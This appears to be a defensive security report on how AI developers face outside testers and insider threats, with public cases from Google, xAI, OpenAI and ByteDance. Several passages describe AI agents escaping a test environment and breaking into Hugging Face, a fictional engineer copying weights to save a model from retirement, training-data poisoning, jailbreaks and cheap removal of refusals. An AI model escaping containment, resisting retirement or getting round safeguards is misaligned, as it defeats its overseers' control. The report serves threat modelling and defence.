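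Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or weights, and that Anthropic's own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day and restored the affected services only after the vendors confirmed their repairs. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, in line with industry practice.

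Both companies had reasons to present the break-in as they did. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, and the news came out within hours of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. Other researchers told Independent en Español (*Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*) that the break-in was a basic failure in third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack. Both judgements can be right, because a basic failure can still be serious and takes less skill to exploit.

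Neither break-in gives a success rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many other attempts failed. The costs are more useful. Larkfield's extortionist could pay Hacktron's model fees 16 times with his $50,000, but he would also need Hacktron's skill and a model that would write the exploit. Both tests also ended early. Hacktron proved it could propose a change to OpenAI's code, but not that the change would have passed human review.

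### Who tests, and with what access

Developers, governments, contractors and volunteers all test these systems, and they see very different parts of them.

| Tester | Usual access | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything, including weights, logs and the model without its filters | Can test every change before customers get it | Shares an employer, a deadline and many assumptions with the people who built the model |
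| Government institute | The model and sometimes its safeguards, by agreement with the developer | Has no competing product to sell, and can draw on government expertise in weapons and espionage | Depends on the developer's cooperation |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Brings experience from other developers | Wants the client's next contract |
| Independent researcher | What any customer has, plus whatever a bounty permits | There are many of them, with ideas nobody planned for | Sees no internal records and may face legal risk |

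The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Non-profit evaluators such as METR are harder to classify because their access varies. They may have only a customer's access to a model in one investigation and see a developer's internal records in the next.

Testers with deeper access have found things that a customer could not. Nasr and colleagues' search program beat the MELON defence more often when given full details of how the defence worked. OpenAI discovered the gap between the fixes it had merged and those it was running by comparing its code with its machines, which an outsider cannot do. After OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess the agents' behaviour.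 It also had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents were running in a research environment that customers cannot see, so testing the public models would have revealed nothing about it.

But access helps only if someone uses it to look for flaws. OpenAI's staff could have examined the forum's image library at any time, but outsiders found the flaw first. Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

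### Each tester with deep access is another insider

If Larkfield gives 12 outside testers accounts that can read the weights, the number of people who could copy them rises from 200 to 212. The testers may also be easier targets than Larkfield's own staff, because Larkfield does not manage their laptops or know who else they work for. Their other clients may include competitors. Cathedral's agents reached messages about Anthropic's models in the autumn, and in November Cathedral agreed to work inside OpenAI, a direct competitor. Nothing suggests that Cathedral passed anything on, but a contractor still knows what it has read when it starts work for a competitor.

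Larkfield could limit the risk by granting access in stages. Its testers would begin with the public interface. If that left a question open, they would get an unfiltered interface that logged every request. Next, they could ask Larkfield's engineers to run particular measurements of the model's internal computations. They would get the weights only for questions that none of this could answer. Until that last stage, no tester could take a copy of the model, although the unfiltered interface could still give a tester dangerous help.

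For the last stage, Larkfield could build a secure testing room, where computers without an outside connection hold the weights, testers leave their own devices at the door, and staff inspect any file that goes out. This makes the weights much harder to copy, but it also slows testing, because testers lack many of their usual tools. Inspecting the files also gives Larkfield a chance to hold back embarrassing results. The contract should therefore let its inspectors remove trade secrets from a report but not findings, with an outsider to settle disputes.

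Neither measure helps much against a tester who deliberately leaks secrets he has memorized, so developers also need to vet testers. Gekker and colleagues include vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among their priorities. Their paper also shows one way to handle a tester's commercial interests. Some of its writers work for Irregular, a testing firm, so the paper includes a declaration of which recommendations could bring the firm business. The reviewers received that declaration before they began.

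Independent researchers may break rules because they have too little access to the systems they want to test. Someone who probes a system without permission can violate computer-crime law or the company's terms of service, even if she reports everything she finds. A safe harbour is a company's written promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts as long as they act in good faith and follow stated rules. OpenAI says in its disclosure policy that it encourages responsible research by hackers acting in good faith.

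A company can make such a promise only on its own behalf. Both break-ins passed through software from other suppliers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have waived those suppliers' rights. Full legal protection would need either similar promises from the suppliers or a change in the law. The rules must also specify what a researcher has to report, an issue Anthropic and Cathedral are arguing about.

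Outside testers also depend on employees who are free to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It did not name the policies. It said the dismissals were unrelated to the researchers' raising safety concerns, and that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

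The researchers deny mishandling information. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the three researchers' public letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, Wang says she received access to an executive's email for recruiting work, asked the IT department to withdraw it afterwards, and later opened a confidential message by accident and told the executive. All three deny any part in leaking information about the design of OpenAI's latest models to the news site The Information.

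It is unclear from the published statements who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the researchers are describing their own conduct. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the three said they were concerned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the dismissals. That could happen even if OpenAI's findings are correct, because staff who do not know which rule the three broke cannot be sure they are following it. At Larkfield, a written list of what employees may show each outside tester would protect the employees as well as the secrets. If Wang's version of events is accurate, closing the account automatically when the recruiting work ended would have prevented the accident.

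## What can an insider do that an outsider cannot?

An employee who wants to steal from Larkfield or sabotage its model can skip much of the work an outside attacker must do. Reese and colleagues point out that outsiders have to get past a company's defences, whereas insiders start with valid credentials and already know the systems. How much work an insider saves depends on what they want to steal or sabotage. In this table, an insider is someone whose job involves the targeted asset, and at Larkfield such people are usually a small share of the staff.

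| Asset | What an outsider must do | What an insider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Break in, find the files, gain permission to read them, and move them out unnoticed | Move the files out unnoticed |
| Post-training data | Break in, or influence the data indirectly through ratings in the public application | Write or edit examples as part of the job, and get them past any review |
| Safeguards | Search for a jailbreak by trial and error | Look up the filters' rules and known misses, or use a version of the model without safeguards |
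| Production settings | Take over an account that can change them | Make a change that looks routine |
| Research know-how | Work it out from the model's behaviour, or get someone to reveal it | Remember it |

Suppose an outsider must complete four steps to steal the weights of Larkfield's flagship model, which take up about a terabyte (500 billion numbers at two bytes each). If each step works half the time, he succeeds once in 16 attempts. An engineer who already works with the weights faces only the last step, so she succeeds half the time. Larkfield also has four chances to notice the outsider, but only one to notice the engineer. These odds are invented, and real ones would vary from step to step.

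An outsider needs a jailbreak to get around a model's safeguards, and finding one for a well-defended model took the UK AI Security Institute's expert more than seven hours. An employee may not need one, because some staff use a model without safeguards for research and testing. Staff may also have a stronger model than the public does. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes what people with this access might do as one of the biggest worries about internal use. An employee can misuse an internal model without stealing anything, and her login looks normal. *Risk Reporting* therefore recommends that developers tell regulators how many people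 can use versions with reduced filters, and how much more their internal models help with weapons or cyberattacks than their public ones do.

Customers cannot change Larkfield's production settings through the public interface, so an outsider has to take over the account of someone who can. An employee with such an account could exempt one customer from the filters with a single edit. If Larkfield's staff make dozens of edits a week, a reviewer would have to notice that this one had no good reason.

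### What a copy of the weights allows

When a customer tries to get forbidden help through Larkfield's interface, the company limits how many requests he can send, filters his messages and the model's answers, keeps a log, and can close his account. If he finds a jailbreak, Larkfield can fix the weakness for everyone.

None of this works against an engineer who has copied the weights and runs them on her own machines. She can send as many requests as her hardware can process, and Larkfield sees none of them. The company can dismiss and sue her, but it cannot switch off her copy or send it a security update. She can also use the copy to prepare attacks on the public service, because the weights let her compute gradients.

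An insider who stole a model's weights could soon train it to stop refusing most requests. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on further training and reduced a 70-billion-parameter chat model's refusal rate to about 1%. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reported that training on harmless examples can have a similar effect. Its tests included GPT-oss-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. Much of this research uses models that anyone can download, but someone with a stolen copy of a private model could retrain it in the same way.

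Customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's service can weaken its refusals, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that removing them takes far fewer resources, and can't be undone, when the weights are public. Larkfield can test and delete a customer's fine-tuned version, but if the engineer posts her copy online, everyone who downloads it before Larkfield gets the page taken down can keep it.

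A stolen copy of a model this size needs expensive hardware to run at a useful speed, and it falls behind as developers release better models. Training away its refusals does not give it knowledge that Larkfield kept out of the pre-training data, although a thief could try to add that knowledge with more training.

### Who can poison which data

Outsiders can try to poison pre-training data because much of it comes from the public web. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get round the model's safeguards. The researcher did this alone and without access to DeepSeek's systems.

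But an outsider can't control which of his pages a developer collects, whether they pass the filters, or whether the model learns what he intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Suppose an outsider publishes 10,000 poisoned pages, Larkfield's software collects 30% of them, and the filters keep 10% of those. The 300 pages that reach the training run could be enough, since researchers have planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents. But he won't find out whether they were until Larkfield releases the model, perhaps months later.

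Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so poisoning them usually requires inside access. An insider can read the code that filters the data and write examples that will pass. If she can also start small training runs, she can check that the examples work before she puts them in the real dataset. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than pre-training data, because developers expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. This is plausible, but Banerjee and Aarne give no measurements of how strictly developers vet either kind of data.

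Outsiders do have one way to influence post-training, which Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote. Some developers use customers' ratings to improve their models. A group of outsiders could prompt a chatbot to give biased answers and rate those answers highly, and over time the ratings could shift the model's behaviour. As with public web pages, the attackers would not know which of their ratings the developer had used.

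Insiders and outsiders can also work together. If an engineer tells an outside accomplice how the filters work, he can write all 10,000 pages to pass them, and about 3,000 will reach the training run instead of 300. The engineer never touches the training data, so Larkfield's logs would record only that she had read the filter code, which may be part of her job.

### Know-how that leaves in a conversation

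Research know-how is harder to guard than a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways to obtain it without authorisation. The study draws on earlier RAND work on model weights, a literature search, and the judgement of 20 experts who took part in a workshop in May 2025.

The 44 methods range from exploiting software flaws to bribery, eavesdropping, burglary and attacks through suppliers. Most of them apply to weights as well. Six are specific to know-how:

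- drawing information out of employees in apparently innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- learning it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

Know-how is harder to protect than weights, largely because it takes up so much less space. An engineer could describe a new training method in 200 words, or about a kilobyte of text, while the weights are a billion times larger. Larkfield can keep the weights on a few servers and set an alarm for large transfers. It can't do the same with the method, because the people who use it need it in their code, documents, messages and heads. The most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that the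 attention mechanism, the idea behind most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Elicitation works because the speaker may not realise she is giving anything away. Suppose a friendly stranger who works for a competitor meets a Larkfield engineer at a conference and asks whether her team has tried a certain way of training on long documents. The engineer says they wasted four months on it. The competitor now knows to skip that experiment, even though she has not described any of Larkfield's methods. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and Larkfield has no log of the conversation.

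Many companies also make know-how easy to find for anyone inside. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters article syndicated by NDTV, reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. In 2023 an outside hacker broke in and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. It says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

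Unlike stolen weights, which are useful immediately, stolen know-how is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. But a company that has these can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times the leader's computing power to reach the same performance, and stolen know-how could remove much of that disadvantage.

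The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit exposed passwords, careless settings or former employees. Because their ratings are opinions about what is feasible rather than counts of incidents, Larkfield can't use them to work out which of the 44 methods it is most likely to face.

### Labellers, engineers, administrators and executives

A data labeller has the least access of the insiders at Larkfield. She can't see the weights or the filter code, and the company can limit her influence on the training data by assigning examples at random. If 50 labellers share 100,000 examples equally, each labels 2,000, including about 10 of the 500 on a particular topic. She would need several accomplices to have much effect on that topic, unless Larkfield let labellers choose their own examples.

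A training engineer can read the weights and the data, knows which experiments worked, and can change the code that runs them. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so her colleagues may mistake sabotage for a bug.

Infrastructure administrators look after machines and accounts. They may be able to copy the weights, give themselves new permissions and delete the records of both, even if they know little about how the model works. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. An administrator could make the swap but would probably need someone else to build the poisoned version.

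An executive may have no account on the training machines but can give orders to the people who do. Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives deserve particular scrutiny. If a company suddenly developed a far more capable model, its leaders might be tempted or pressured to give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests. The usual controls might not stop them, because senior leaders can often override security rules, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews meant to catch misconduct.

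Some evidence suggests that executives have this much power over security. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times article, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible, and the company added no safeguards, according to the employees. OpenAI says that it takes security concerns seriously. The dispute was about priorities, and nobody accused the executives of trying to corrupt a model. But executives who can refuse a request for more monitoring because of a deadline could also refuse it for a worse reason.

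Banerjee and Aarne support their argument with the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, which show that unaccountable leaders can do great damage. The cases also show how much executives depend on other people. Volkswagen needed engineers to write the software that cheated emissions tests, and employees helped to expose Theranos. An executive who wanted a secret loyalty in Larkfield's model would have to find engineers who could build it, and any of them might refuse or report the request.

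A training engineer may be able to tamper with a model without anyone else's help. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that junior researchers and engineers have direct access to training systems, data and weights, and that their actions attract less attention than an executive's. Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at one company sabotaged training by altering code, although few details are public. A junior employee is therefore better placed than an executive to make one small change without being noticed, but an executive has the advantage if the change has to survive audits, staff turnover and several new versions of the model.

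Executives could become more dangerous as AI systems take over engineering work, because they would need fewer human accomplices and so fewer people would have the chance to object. Claude already writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer.

### Does a stolen password make an outsider an insider?

Anyone who steals the engineer's password can do whatever her account allows, so the distinction between insiders and outsiders may seem meaningless. Hacktron's researchers took over OpenAI employees' accounts and used one to reach the company's code. Outsiders can also get accounts by being hired. Gekker and colleagues describe schemes in which people use stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs, and warn that most technology companies' background checks are not good enough to stop them.

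The objection is correct about how much damage an account can do, but Larkfield also needs to know how an attacker is likely to behave and what might stop him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put malicious insiders in the same class as a team of ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million and several months to spend. They do so because defending against either takes a similar investment, but they add that the measures only partly overlap.

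An engineer at the company knows which server holds the weights, which alerts staff actually read, and what her own normal activity looks like. An outsider who steals her password has to explore. If he tries 30 unfamiliar servers and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of raising an alert, there is a 79% chance that he sets off at least one. AI is reducing part of the insider's advantage. NDTV notes that OpenAI's main code repository was so complicated that it may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search that much material. They would find it harder to learn which alerts the security team usually ignores, unless someone had written it down.

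An employee also has more time. The thief may lose his access as soon as the engineer changes her password or Larkfield notices an unfamiliar laptop. The engineer can wait months for a better model or for an observant colleague to go on holiday. She can also add a few poisoned examples a week as part of her normal work.

An insider also has the trust of colleagues. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a fictional security engineer, Marcus, who has become attached to an AI model and wants to save it before his company retires it. The company uses two-party authorisation, a rule that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. Marcus asks a colleague to approve copying the weights to another company machine, which he has already compromised, supposedly for disaster recovery. The colleague knows him to be extremely careful and sees little reason to worry. The paper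 compares Marcus to Robert Hanssen, a respected FBI agent who repeatedly spied for the KGB. An outsider using Marcus's password could send the same request, but might not be able to answer the colleague's questions about it.

The employee is more exposed to prosecution than an outsider. Larkfield knows her name and address, while a hacker in another country may never appear in court. Banerjee and Aarne consider it moderately likely that insiders will try to tamper with models, and think the severe legal penalties deter some of them. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested it against an employee who corrupted a model using access she was allowed to have. The threat of prosecution is also weaker for someone who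 got the job under a stolen identity, because Larkfield doesn't know who that person is.

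## What have insiders at AI companies done?

Few cases of insider wrongdoing at AI companies are public, and most accounts rest on one side's claims. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, is the best documented because prosecutors had to present their evidence at trial.

### Theft of documents

Google hired Ding in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. It covered Google's AI chips, its custom network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. The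 department does not mention model weights in its description of the stolen secrets.

Press accounts differ on the volume of material. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, and that prosecutors counted pages at the trial. All three figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other.

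While at Google, Ding discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese start-up, then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was in China promoting his company.

According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed a separate upload in early December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before.

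A grand jury originally indicted Ding on four counts of theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. By the trial he faced 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, and in January 2026 the jury convicted him on all of them. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

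On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the conviction and acquitted Ding of espionage, Reuters reports in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the prosecution's evidence about his intentions came from months after the uploads, such as his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023.

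The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, saying that the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of his actions. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, so the sentence weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument that severe penalties deter insiders. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

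Xuechen Li was an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI and helped develop its Grok model. xAI sued him in August 2025, and International Business Times' *Who is Xuechen Li?* sets out the company's allegations. xAI claims that Li copied confidential files about its AI technology from his work laptop to personal devices, renamed and compressed them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. Three days later he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, about two weeks after he resigned, during a periodic review of its security software. It also says that Li admitted at a later meeting that he had taken the files, but has not given the company full access to his accounts.

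These remain xAI's claims. The company also sued OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The ruling did not settle what Li took.

OpenAI makes a similar accusation against a man who joined it from Apple, stayed six months and went back. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), OpenAI told a court on 14 October that he had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. The files allegedly concerned at least one unreleased device and included images of the device, manufacturing data and supplier information. OpenAI says he sent some of them just after midnight on 2 June, his last day, and that it learned of this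 from a forensic investigation prompted by a lawsuit.

Apple replied that it had not been able to find any of OpenAI's confidential information. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple* adds that OpenAI accused the former employee of presenting its product plans to senior Apple executives. WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged in formal counterclaims on 27 November that he did so in July at Apple's request. WAM mentions dozens of documents sent to personal phone numbers instead of the 100-plus files sent to personal accounts. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of the same material.

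Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July, prompted the investigation. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* reports Apple's claims that OpenAI staff used a stolen Apple laptop and asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. By 30 November, Apple was alleging the theft of 481 trade secrets, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. Apple accuses Tang Tan, who left the company and became OpenAI's hardware chief, of moving tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. Each company accuses the other of benefiting from an insider, and each has a commercial reason to make its losses sound large. The disputed secrets are mainly about devices and the business of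 making them, not AI models.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that the recorder had been there for about two days. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, who was not authorized to attend those meetings, planted the recorder.

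The recorder used a small controller that sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. No camera covered the inside of the room at the time, so there is no footage of anyone installing it. OpenAI then put a camera in, which prosecutors say filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. They also cite questions sent to a chatbot from his wife's account about building an audio recorder and encrypting its memory card. OpenAI says it used its own AI product to help identify him. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer at the time said he had booked the trip in advance.

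OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but investigators found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to a prosecution filing of 23 November described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. The files included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Someone had sorted them by date, renamed them by content and made AI transcripts of some. Prosecutors say Alfozan appears to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. They also found a photograph on his phone of a confidential document that seems to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

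According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government. A recorder installed on 28 September cannot have captured meetings from earlier in the month, so if the dates are right, Alfozan must have used another device or installed this one more than once. CBS News reports that his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

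Prosecutors also say he exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to return and join a Saudi AI initiative. They say he agreed, but told the royal he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested. Antena 3 reports that he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister and repeatedly asked OpenAI's tool Codex about the company's meetings with the minister's department. An engineer's ability to search for such meetings is consistent with employees' earlier warnings that OpenAI gave staff too much internal access.

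Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for Saudi Arabia, and none of this proves that he was. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he let investigators examine his phone. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Many Saudi professionals in California have ordinary reasons to know officials from home, and Alfozan had spoken openly on a podcast about eventually going back.

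The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because theft of trade secrets also requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

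OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The November filings do not contradict this. The recordings could still be valuable without those files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed hidden recorders among the ways to steal research know-how. Executives may discuss in one meeting what a thief would otherwise have to piece together from many documents.

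### Sabotage and unauthorised changes

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with a model's training. This is probably the intern case that Reese and colleagues mention. ByteDance later said that in June and July he had written and altered code to disrupt training runs for the research project he worked on, because he was unhappy with how his team shared computing resources. The company's public statements did not explain how it identified him.

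Anonymous posters claimed online that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected. It sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage when addressing customers and to emphasise it in court, so the amount it claimed is only a rough guide to what it lost.

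xAI's model Grok receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. In February 2025, users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. xAI removed the instruction.

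On 14 May 2025 the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the review process. It did not name the person responsible or explain the motive.

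xAI then announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they can't easily confirm that the published version is the one in use. The new checks address the more basic problem, that one person could change what Grok told every user on X. Both changes came to light because Grok's behaviour or instructions were visibly strange. An employee who made it slightly more favourable to one company's products could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

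### The cases compared

| Case | Access | Taken or changed | Time before discovery | How it came to light | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Data-centre engineering documents | More than 2,000 pages | About 19 months | A presentation to investors, then network records | Seven theft convictions; appeal pending |
| Li, xAI | Work on the Grok model | Allegedly, confidential AI files | About two and a half weeks | Periodic review of security software | Claims against him unproven |
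| Former OpenAI employee, now at Apple | Hardware projects | Allegedly, more than 100 files | About four months after his last day | Forensic investigation during a lawsuit | OpenAI's counterclaims pending |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | The building, but not the meetings | Allegedly, dozens of recorded meetings and conversations | Up to a month | Staff found a recorder | Not guilty plea; trial due in January |
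| Intern, ByteDance | Training code for a research project | Allegedly, training runs | One to two months | Not explained | Dismissed in 2024, then sued |
| Employee, xAI, February 2025 | Grok's system prompt | An instruction to ignore some sources | Unknown | Users read the prompt | Change reversed |
| Unnamed person, xAI, May 2025 | Grok's system prompt | An instruction on a political topic | Less than a day | Users saw strange answers | Change reversed; nobody named |

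Routine checks exposed Li's alleged copying and, according to Antena 3, Alfozan's recorder. In four of the other cases, the company learned of the problem through an investor event, a lawsuit or its own users. Companies discovered changes that the public could see soonest, while Ding's uploads went undetected for more than a year even though Google had records of them.

All four people accused of taking information had left, or were about to leave, when their employers found out. People changing jobs have an obvious reason to take files, but companies also look more closely at departing staff, so the pattern may partly reflect whom they check. An insider who keeps her job and passes on a few pages a month would be much less likely to appear in the table.

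### Has an insider stolen a model's weights?

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, says that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. None of the 2026 cases changes that. Ding took documents about infrastructure, the dispute between Apple and OpenAI is mainly about hardware, and OpenAI says it has no indications that Alfozan took weights. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the two security companies that broke into them during the year did not reach weights either.

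Weights have leaked, however. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024 a model that the French developer Mistral had not publicly released appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. That employee was an insider because they had authorised access to the weights, even though they did not work for Mistral.

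Whether these leaks count as theft depends on the definition. Meta and Mistral had chosen to share the files with other organisations, and nobody is known to have broken into secure storage or copied a leading company's best model. But the leaks made the models available to anyone, which a thief acting for one competitor would probably try to avoid. Larkfield's outside testers and business partners could cause the same kind of leak if they held copies of its models.

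### What a record this small can show

In the public cases, trusted employees at large AI companies have taken secrets, and insiders there have changed a model's behaviour without permission. These cases cannot show how often this happens, because a case becomes public only if someone detects and discloses it. As a hypothetical example, if companies detected 60% of incidents and disclosed half of those, seven public cases would imply about 23 incidents in total. If they detected 20% and disclosed a quarter of those, the total would be 140. Nobody has measured the real percentages.

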